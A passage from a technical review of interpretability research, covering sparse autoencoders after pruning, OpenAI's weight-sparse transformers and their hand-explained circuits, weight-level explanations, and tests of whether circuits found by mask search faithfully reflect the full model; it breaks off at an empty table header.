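Wanda did worse at every sparsity up to 40%, and by 50% neither version was usable. This is unusual, since Wanda at 50% did only moderate damage to the models tested by Sun and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Gemma 3 may be especially fragile, or something may have gone wrong with the pruning or the measurement. The figures for Gemma 2 are also hard to interpret, because even the dense model had a perplexity of 410. Borobia and colleagues suspect that they tested it on pieces of text that were too short.

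A pruned model can keep more of its original features than another and still perform worse. At 30% sparsity, Gemma 3 kept 66.9% of its features when pruned with Wanda and 52.1% with magnitude pruning, but the Wanda version was much worse at predicting text.

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable to pruning because they represent general information and depend on weights that many features share. But the pattern could also come from how they trained the SAEs. Changing an SAE's random starting values changed its features much more than lightly pruning the model did. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different starting values had at most 3.9% of their features in common, while SAEs trained on a dense model and a lightly pruned one often had 50–80% in common.

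Borobia and colleagues used the same seed as their reference for these comparisons, so both SAEs in each pair began from the same random values, which probably explains the high matches. A feature that is rarely active receives few training updates, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs. Rare features would then appear to survive even if pruning had no special effect on them.

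Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's predictions. They took the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the worst, set each to zero in turn and measured how much the prediction for the next token changed. The effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%. They conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

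This test may not have been sensitive enough to find a difference. It replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which misses about 37% of the variation for dense Gemma 3. If the comparison was with the untouched model, every measurement included this error as well as the effect of removing one feature. Only 64 of the 9,216 features are active on any given token, so removing a typical feature often changes nothing. If the reconstruction error accounted for most of the change, one would expect near-identical scores like these.

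### Reusing an old autoencoder

Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, so someone who has trained one on a dense model may want to keep using it after pruning. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested whether this works on Gemma-2-2B with half its weights removed by Wanda. In one middle layer, they compared an SAE from the dense model with a new one trained on the pruned model. For the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the old SAE reproduced 86.7% of the variation in the pruned model's activations and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider for the output of the feed-forward layer, where the old SAE reproduced 63.1% and the new one 75.0%.

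The old SAE was sometimes better at separating facts. One test involved changing the features linked to a single fact, such as the country a city is in, and checking whether that fact changed in the model's output while others stayed the same. For the feed-forward layer, the old SAE scored higher on all six kinds of fact. For the residual stream, each SAE scored higher on three. The new SAE may not have been as well trained, so these results don't show that pruning made the model harder to interpret.

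In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte and colleagues worked out how badly an old SAE can fail. Let x be an activation in the dense model, x + δ the same activation after pruning, and f(x) the SAE's reconstruction of x. Pruning moves the activation that the SAE has to match by the length of δ. The reconstruction also moves, by at most L times that length, where L measures how sharply the SAE's output can change. The new error is therefore at most

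‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives a limit on the average squared error:

(√e₀ + (1 + L)ε)²

Here e₀ is the SAE's average squared error on the dense model, and ε² is the average squared length of δ, which Gupte and colleagues call the perturbation energy. If e₀ is 4, L is 1 and ε² is 1, the limit is (2 + 2)² = 16. A pruning method that halved the perturbation energy would lower the limit to about 11.7.

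For a single layer, perturbation energy is the output error that SparseGPT is designed to minimise. Wanda uses a rougher estimate of this error, and magnitude pruning ignores the inputs. The theory therefore predicts that magnitude pruning will do the most harm to an old SAE and SparseGPT the least.

The bound doesn't strictly apply to the models that Gupte and colleagues studied most closely. It assumes that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the SAE's output. The SAEs for Gemma 2 use an activation function called JumpReLU, which jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold, so they have no finite L. Even where the bound holds, it limits only the worst-case error, and the actual error may be much lower.

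The prediction held for magnitude pruning. At 50% sparsity in Gemma-2-2B, its perturbation energy was roughly twice that of the other two methods, and the old SAEs worked clearly worse on average. SparseGPT had slightly less perturbation energy than Wanda in every part of the model, as the theory predicts, but the SAEs did better after Wanda on most measures. Gupte and colleagues claim that their ordering holds without exception across measures and layers, but their detailed results include exceptions. In two late layers, for instance, magnitude pruning scored higher on one test than the other two methods and the dense model.

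They also report that the middle layers are the most sensitive to pruning. The table shows how far three scores fell below those of the dense model at 50% sparsity. The first is the share of variation that the SAE reproduces. The second measures whether deleting features can stop a classifier from using a misleading clue, such as gender when it predicts someone's profession. The third measures whether deleting the features for one class affects only that class.

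| Layers | Pruning | Variation reproduced | Removing a misleading clue | Affecting one class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Magnitude | 6% | 34% | 31% |
| Early | Wanda | 2% | 13% | 30% |
| Middle | Magnitude | 11% | 57% | 79% |
| Middle | Wanda | 3% | 21% | 28% |
| Late | Magnitude | 13% | 18% | 83% |
| Late | Wanda | 1% | 4% | 24% |

The middle layers did clearly worst only on the test with the misleading clue. With magnitude pruning, the late layers did slightly worse than the middle layers on the other two tests. The table also shows that an SAE can still reproduce most of the activations after its features have become much less useful for experiments on the model.

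The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy of their own, so Gupte and colleagues suggest that the damage there comes from earlier layers. But late layers also receive damage from earlier layers, and the theory doesn't explain why they would be less affected. In a preliminary test, Gupte and colleagues pruned early layers less and later layers more, keeping average sparsity at 50%. Perplexity fell from 212 to 148 for the Wanda model and from 141 to 98 for the SparseGPT model.

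An explanation of how a network works can become wrong after pruning, even when the parts it describes are still there. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) deleted 30% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 but left untouched a known circuit for choosing between two names. After the pruning, parts of the circuit that had favoured the right name favoured the wrong one.

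How well an SAE trained on the dense model works on the pruned model doesn't show whether the pruned model is easier to understand. The SAE will do best if pruning hardly changes the activations, and in that case the pruned model's features are about as clear or as muddled as before. If it fails, the pruned model might still be easy to understand with a new SAE. Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs, but they mainly measured how closely the new features matched the old ones, which is also a test of similarity.

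A more direct comparison is to train a new SAE on each model and measure how much of the variation in the activations the SAE misses when using the same number of active features. In Llama, the new SAEs missed 35.6% for the dense model, 37.3% after Wanda removed 30% of the weights and 37.6% after it removed 50%, so pruning made the activations slightly harder to rebuild. In Gemma 3, the share missed fell from 36.7% to 24.1% at 60% sparsity. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning had simplified the activations, but the pruned model had a perplexity of 110,751, so its activations were no longer of much use for predicting text.

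## Training transformers with most weights at zero

Pruning a finished language model does little to separate features that already overlap, so in November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead held most weights at zero during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

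With 1 million nonzero weights, a network can have 10,000 neurons with 100 connections each, or 100,000 neurons with ten each. If a concept is spread across 50 neurons, a neuron with ten connections can't receive input from all of them, so the network performs better if it stores each concept in one or two neurons.

### Cutting after every training step

The models resemble GPT-2, usually have eight layers, and are trained only on Python. OpenAI's GPT-4 models generated the training text, with 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code.

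In each training step, AdamW first updates all the weights. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, including the embedding matrices. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A deleted weight can become nonzero again, unlike in ordinary pruning. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are now 0.80, 0.02, 0 and 0. AdamW changes them to 0.79, 0.01, 0.03 and −0.005. The cut keeps 0.79 and 0.03, so the third weight replaces the second. But a weight at zero has only one step to grow larger than the smallest kept weight, because otherwise the next cut resets it to zero. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method could explore different sets of connections more efficiently.

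This amounts to magnitude pruning at every step, but ranking weights by size probably does less harm here than in a finished network, because the remaining weights keep adapting. Gao and colleagues also tried learning which weights to keep, using a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, and got a slightly higher loss at every sparsity. They used ordinary weight decay as well, though it rarely produces zeros.

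Training starts with a dense network. The permitted number of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate rises in proportion to one over the square root of that number, so cutting the nonzero weights to a hundredth multiplies the learning rate by ten. Without this adjustment, reducing the number of weights gradually brought no benefit. The team also found a bug that made some parts of the model sparse much faster than intended. Fixing it made the results very slightly worse, so they left it in.

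The models also mildly limit activations, keeping only the quarter furthest from zero at several points in each layer. A stricter limit worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

The one dense component is a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Some of the models have only 0.9 million nonzero weights, so that count evidently excludes the table. Each entry is at least easy to interpret, since it only makes one token more or less likely after another.

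### Extracting a circuit

Even 0.9 million weights are too many to read, so Gao and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

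The nodes in these circuits are very small. A node can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, they keep the model's weights fixed and learn an on/off switch for each node:

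1. Give each node a number between −1 and 1, and switch the node on if its number is positive.
2. Replace the activation of every switched-off node with its average over the pretraining data.
3. Adjust the numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each node that is on.
4. Find how many nodes are needed to reach a task loss of 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Step 3 needs a trick, because a switch jumps from off to on and its slope is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent can't adjust it. Gao and colleagues use the real switch to compute the model's output and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to compute the gradient.

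They ran this procedure 256 times for each model and task to find good settings. The learned switches gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. Probabilities were often badly calibrated, so the team rescaled and shifted the circuits' final scores before measuring the loss. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

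On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio was similar at every target task loss. Removing a circuit from the full sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of the difference may come from counting nonzero weights as edges. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but might have 15 in a sparse one. A person has less to read in the sparse model, but that doesn't mean it uses one-sixteenth as many neurons.

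Capability and circuit size depend on several choices:

| Change to a sparse model | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger |

Widening the model helps with both because each neuron has fewer connections and there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights. The effect of more training text is less encouraging because the most capable models train on far more text than these did.

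Sparser models were not simpler by every measure. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two activation values. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. A node that needs many values is harder to describe, because an explanation must cover how strongly it is active as well as when.

Across models of different sizes and sparsities, the average circuit had very roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The three circuits that the team explained by hand were much smaller. The team chose them because they looked simple, but each still took about a day of a researcher's time.

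### The quotation mark circuit

The clearest circuit closes strings in Python. After code such as `print("hello`, the model has to choose a double quotation mark because the string opened with one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

It relies on one attention head. An attention head computes a key and a value for each token so far, and a query for the latest token. The head multiplies the query by every key, turns the products into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares.

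The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and acts as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type of mark as its value.
3. The query is always positive, so the head gives the largest share to the token with the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the text.
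4. A positive result favours a closing double mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

Suppose the product of query and key is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for 19 other tokens. The opening mark's share of the attention is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or about 95.5%. If the type value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs 0.955 or −0.955, and the words inside the string hardly affect that output.

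Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on their general training data. The pretraining loss rose by 0.000026 when they replaced the query with a constant and by 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant captures most of the query's effect on the loss, but not all. They also show a node that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a good example, and other nodes show less clear patterns.

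The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that the two neurons and the head's two channels have. Someone who began with the weights, without knowing the task, would also have to make sense of the other 32. Gao and colleagues think this would be possible for a circuit of this size.

### The bracket counter and its mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` needs one, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3` needs two. The circuit detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's values by attending evenly over the text. If this average exceeds a threshold, a later head makes two brackets more likely.

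The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit wrongly closes it with one bracket.

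Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the full, unpruned model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Its errors varied with the activation of the channel that holds the average. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average, and such a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

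These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's low task loss, because they concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, but this doesn't show that they contain the same circuit, since any method that averages over the text would have this weakness.

After some manual simplification, the circuit has seven nodes and four edges. The model also repeats part of the calculation in another attention layer and amplifies the result in its last feed-forward layer. Gao and colleagues removed these parts and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

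They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including those at zero, and AdamW stores running averages for all of them.

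Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring to carry any number to any part of the chip. They conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, hoping that the same kinds of circuit also occur in larger dense models.

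Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the half-pruned Llama-3.1-8B has 4.5 billion. In more complex tasks, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, but a little superposition may be useful to a network. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the limit on size and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

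The behaviours that people most want to explain may also need much larger circuits. When Gao posted a summary of the team's results online, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need AI systems to help read them.

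*Sparse Transformer* offers more encouraging evidence about width, from models that limit activations instead of weights. It describes 35 small models trained on children's stories. They varied in the width of their feed-forward layers (M, relative to the rest of the model) and in how many neurons could be active in each layer at once (K). In the 28 models with a limit and the seven without one, wider layers and more active neurons both lowered the loss. The fitted formula is

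loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. In an automated test, a language model described a neuron and then used the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for a model with eight active neurons per layer and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity.

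But these models have only five layers, and their weights are dense. Their results suggest that extra width can make up for sparse activations with a moderate increase in resources, but this doesn't reduce the resources that sparse weights require. Very wide layers also wasted neurons. With the widest layers and eight active neurons, 22.9% of all neurons were almost never active.

### Explaining one weight at a time

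A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin et al., April 2026) introduced a public viewer for parts of OpenAI's sparse model and described a project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim to explain the model's individual weights. They aimed to write a short program for each weight that predicts when the weight matters.

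In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim published results from a method that sets a weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. They give these tokens to a language model, which generates up to 100 short tests, such as "is this token *import* or *from*?" They score each test by keeping the weight active only where the test is true, and then only where it is false.

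Let L be the normal loss and L₀ the loss with the weight always at zero. Let L₁ be the loss when the weight works only where the test is true, and L₂ the loss when it works only where the test is false. The share of the damage that is repaired in each case is

r = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

v = (L₀ − L₂) / (L₀ − L)

and the score is the smaller of r and 1 − v. A good test has a high r and a low v. For example, if L is 2.000, L₀ is 2.010, L₁ is 2.001 and L₂ is 2.008, then r is 0.9, v is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best test scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. A test that is true at random scores about as much as the share of tokens it covers, so under this rule it would score about 0.5 at most.

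The best of 100 tests may look good by luck, so the researchers score it again on new text. Their strictest measure also requires that, across different samples of text, the score stays clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get. They compared OpenAI's model with three others. Two of these, one sparse and one dense, came from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). Drori reproduced Gao and colleagues' main results but doubts that the extracted circuits show what the models compute.

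| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | General text | 0.4% |

Other figures for the same project are higher because they use an easier standard. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier workshop abstract, counts every weight that passed its test once on new text, and gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The abstract of the July version gives 12–31% for sparse models, apparently also before discarding unreliable descriptions. The stricter measure lowers all the figures, especially those for dense models. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples of text, compared with 85–90% in the sparse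 models.

The percentages also depend on which language model writes the tests. Using a different one changed some percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the order of the four models, so the comparison between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Individual weights can show details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, and another stops the model from closing a string too early. No test using only the current token could explain the neuron, and the best one scored −0.98. When the tests could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the best score was 0.83.

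Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust explanation of this kind. Some may depend on meaning or on longer stretches of text, which these short tests can't capture. A successful test shows when a weight matters, but learning what it contributes still requires working out what the neurons at either end represent.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models need so much compute that it might be more practical to use them to explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and connecting the two with bridges. A bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

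The team trained the bridges partly by reducing their translation errors. They also ran hybrid models, which start in one network, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalised hybrids whose predictions differed from the dense model's. This encourages the sparse model to do a similar job to the dense model at each layer, because otherwise the rest of the dense model couldn't use the sparse model's activations. A model with four attention and four feed-forward layers could switch between networks in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so the team trained only on hybrids that switch once.

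They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines that need a colon, such as "while True", from lines that don't, such as "return True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

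These tests show that the sparse model can help find directions that control the dense model's behaviour, but not that the dense model produces that behaviour through the same steps. The team chose the channels by hand and used only small, four-layer models. Using a bridge still requires computing power to train a sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the amount needed by training one only on text related to a narrow concern, such as deception.

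### Splitting dense matrices into sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, instead of training a separate sparse model. This adds a layer of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs, and each unit reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. A unit with 100 inputs and 100 outputs uses 200 weights but affects 10,000 entries of the product, so the product of two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one.

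The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a list of the layer's inputs on sample text. This is the same kind of output error that SparseGPT minimises, but here the limit applies to the total number of nonzero weights in A and B. The calculation alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed.

Yan and colleagues tested their method on one matrix at a time, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5-27B. It needed less than 1% as much text as methods that train a replacement for part of the model, and its circuits had fewer edges for the same effect on a task. They also tested two methods that split a matrix exactly into dense factors, and both needed more edges. The smaller circuits therefore came from the sparse connections, since adding units between the factors was not enough.

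They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2's layers and compared the result with a model that they trained to be sparse from the start:

| Model | Text used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split matrices | 4.2 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
| Split matrices, finetuned | 20.6 million tokens | 26.77 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.88 billion tokens | 26.77 million | 3.45 |

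The comparison leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. That is reasonable for someone who already has a dense model to explain, but it doesn't show that splitting matrices can replace the kind of training Gao and colleagues used. Both networks had about 68% fewer weights than GPT-2's original matrices, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models had 99.9% of their weights at zero. The two networks' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the network trained to be sparse had almost no effect or helped, so the method had failed to find the parts that mattered.

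The new units may still be hard to read because they have so many connections. For one GPT-2 matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, Yan and colleagues' main setting leaves half as many weights as the original. If there are about 770 units in the middle, as their later analysis suggests, each has around 1,500 connections on average. They inspected six important units from a circuit that compares numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. How the matrix splits also depends on the sample text and the settings, so these units are not the only possible parts of the model.

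### Making a dense model use fewer connections

Other researchers keep a model's weights dense and finetune it to use fewer connections between its parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for the links through which attention moves information between tokens. Each link has a gate that is open or shut, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss below a target.

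GPT-2 used 0.22% of its links after finetuning, and OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, used 0.44%. Loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. Circuits in the finetuned models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. OLMo-7B is much larger than any model that Gao and colleagues trained, but the edges in its circuits connect whole heads and layers, and the calculation inside each part remains dense.

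*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) finetunes a model to perform one behaviour with fewer connections. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining edges between attention heads and feed-forward layers, then trains a small set of extra weights to restore the original model's outputs. If task accuracy or general text prediction worsens too much, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

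Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the procedure without changing any weights gave larger circuits in 29 cases. The finetuning had therefore moved the behaviour into fewer connections, and a better search of the original model would not have found circuits this small.

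Senthil Kumar tested whether such a circuit still describes the original model, using a task that involves choosing the right name in a sentence. Other researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2. The condensed circuit had 24 attention heads, 17 of which had known roles in the earlier account. A circuit of similar accuracy from the original model had 61 heads, including 36 with no known role. In 10 of 11 cases, condensed circuits also predicted the original models' mistakes better than circuits of the same size taken from those models.

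## Whether circuits found by pruning show what a network computes

A circuit can reproduce a network's answers without working the way the network does, and researchers often check only the answers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), for example, calls a circuit faithful if ablating every edge outside it leaves the network's behaviour on the task unchanged. But ablating most of a network changes how the rest works, and a search through many possible ablations may find one that makes the network get the right answers in a new way.

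### How deleting parts can build a mechanism

Suppose a network has to choose between "he" and "she", and two of its nodes respond to the gender of a name. Let g be 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one. The first node adds g to the score for "she" and the second subtracts g, so they cancel out and the name doesn't affect the full network's choice. A search that replaces the second node with its average, which is zero, leaves a circuit that gets every pronoun right. The circuit's one node has an obvious meaning, but the circuit uses gender to choose a pronoun and the full network doesn't.

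Larger networks offer many more chances for this to happen. Twenty nodes can form about a million circuits, and the mask search that Gao and colleagues used is designed to find those with a low task loss. Drori cites earlier experiments in which similar masks made image networks with random weights perform well. Researchers learned only the mask in these experiments, whereas they still have to train a lottery ticket after choosing its weights. Learning a mask is therefore a kind of training, and it can give a circuit an ability that the network didn't have.

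### Four tests of sparse circuits

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, and the other three had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

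He then tested whether the circuits matched what the full models did. First, he replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense one, in which the right word after a text such as "when leo went to the woods," was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word a probability of around 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is still some evidence of whether a model has learned a task. But 30 nodes is few enough that someone who saw only the circuit could easily believe the model had learned the nonsense rule.

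The second test concerned an attention head that, in the full model, attends from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In a text of seven tokens, the head passes on about a seventh of the name's value, which is weaker but still distinguishes male from female. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

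Third, some nodes had different meanings before and after pruning. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from other sentences and lowered the score for a question mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question. Another node detected the gender of the first name in the circuit but not in the full model. The change was less serious for a third node, which was negative for female names in the circuit and positive for male names in the full model, so it was higher for male names in both.

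The fourth test used prompts with two names, where the pronoun has to match the first. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of prompts with opposite genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule, which always fails on same-gender prompts. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Both kinds of circuit had a low task loss, so the loss couldn't show which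 kind described the model.

### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem comes from how normalisation layers rescale activations. Suppose the last normalisation layer takes two activations as input. The first favours the right answer and equals 3, because ten nodes each add 0.3 to it. The second represents everything else and equals 4. The layer divides both by their root mean square, √((3² + 4²)/2) = 3.54, so the first becomes 0.85.

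Suppose a circuit keeps one of the ten nodes and sets the rest to zero. The two numbers are 0.3 and 0, and their root mean square is 0.21. After normalisation the first number is 1.41, so one node alone gives a stronger answer than the full model. Drori found that activations before the last normalisation layer were smaller in pruned models than in full ones.

Drori closed this loophole by running the full model on the same text and using its scales in the circuit. In the example, the circuit would then have to divide by 3.54, and its answer would shrink to 0.085. With the scales frozen this way, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Freezing made the circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so it doesn't solve the whole problem. He adds that he chose the search settings once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice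 could have affected all 100 runs.

### What follows for sparse training

Drori limits his conclusion to the method of extracting circuits and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A sparse model could contain simple mechanisms that a poor search misses.

His circuits also differ from those of Gao and colleagues. He set the ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, though one reply to his post reports the opposite in other experiments. He now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed around 100 nodes. The four tests therefore show that this kind of search can mislead, but not that any particular circuit Gao and colleagues published is wrong. The bracket-counting circuit has better support, because it predicted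 mistakes that the full model then made.

Gao and colleagues themselves say that using averages, or mean ablation, is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They compare it with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing has two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should make no difference.
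- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other text should make no difference.

Their circuits don't fully meet this standard. They found even the second requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which tests only one replacement value for each node. They still defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise. They argue that unusual activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look easier to interpret than it is.

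That argument is sound for ablations chosen without regard to the result, but a mask search selects the unusual ablations that help. Gao and colleagues' reverse test, which ablates the circuit itself, shows that the full model needs those nodes. However, a node that the full model needs can still do a different job in the circuit.

Mean ablation is stricter than activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value from a paired prompt and so leaves intact anything the two prompts share. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found that patching made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfying circuits.

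The choice of ablation can also change what a circuit is supposed to explain. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways that ablation experiments vary. Suppose the task is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. If the ablated nodes are set to their average values over such sentences, those values still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If the nodes are set to zero, the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed.

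### Making deletion harder to exploit

In the example with two cancelling nodes, the circuit works only while the second node stays deleted. One way to catch this problem is to let an adversary restore deleted nodes, fully or partly, in whatever combination does the most damage. If the deleted nodes are irrelevant, the output should hardly change. In the example, the adversary would restore the second node and the circuit would fail.

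In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each a rank-1 matrix, and searched for the pieces needed to make one prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The table shows this probability for two circuits when the other pieces are deleted completely, restored by random amounts or restored by an adversary.

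| Search method | Pieces kept | Others deleted | Random amounts | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
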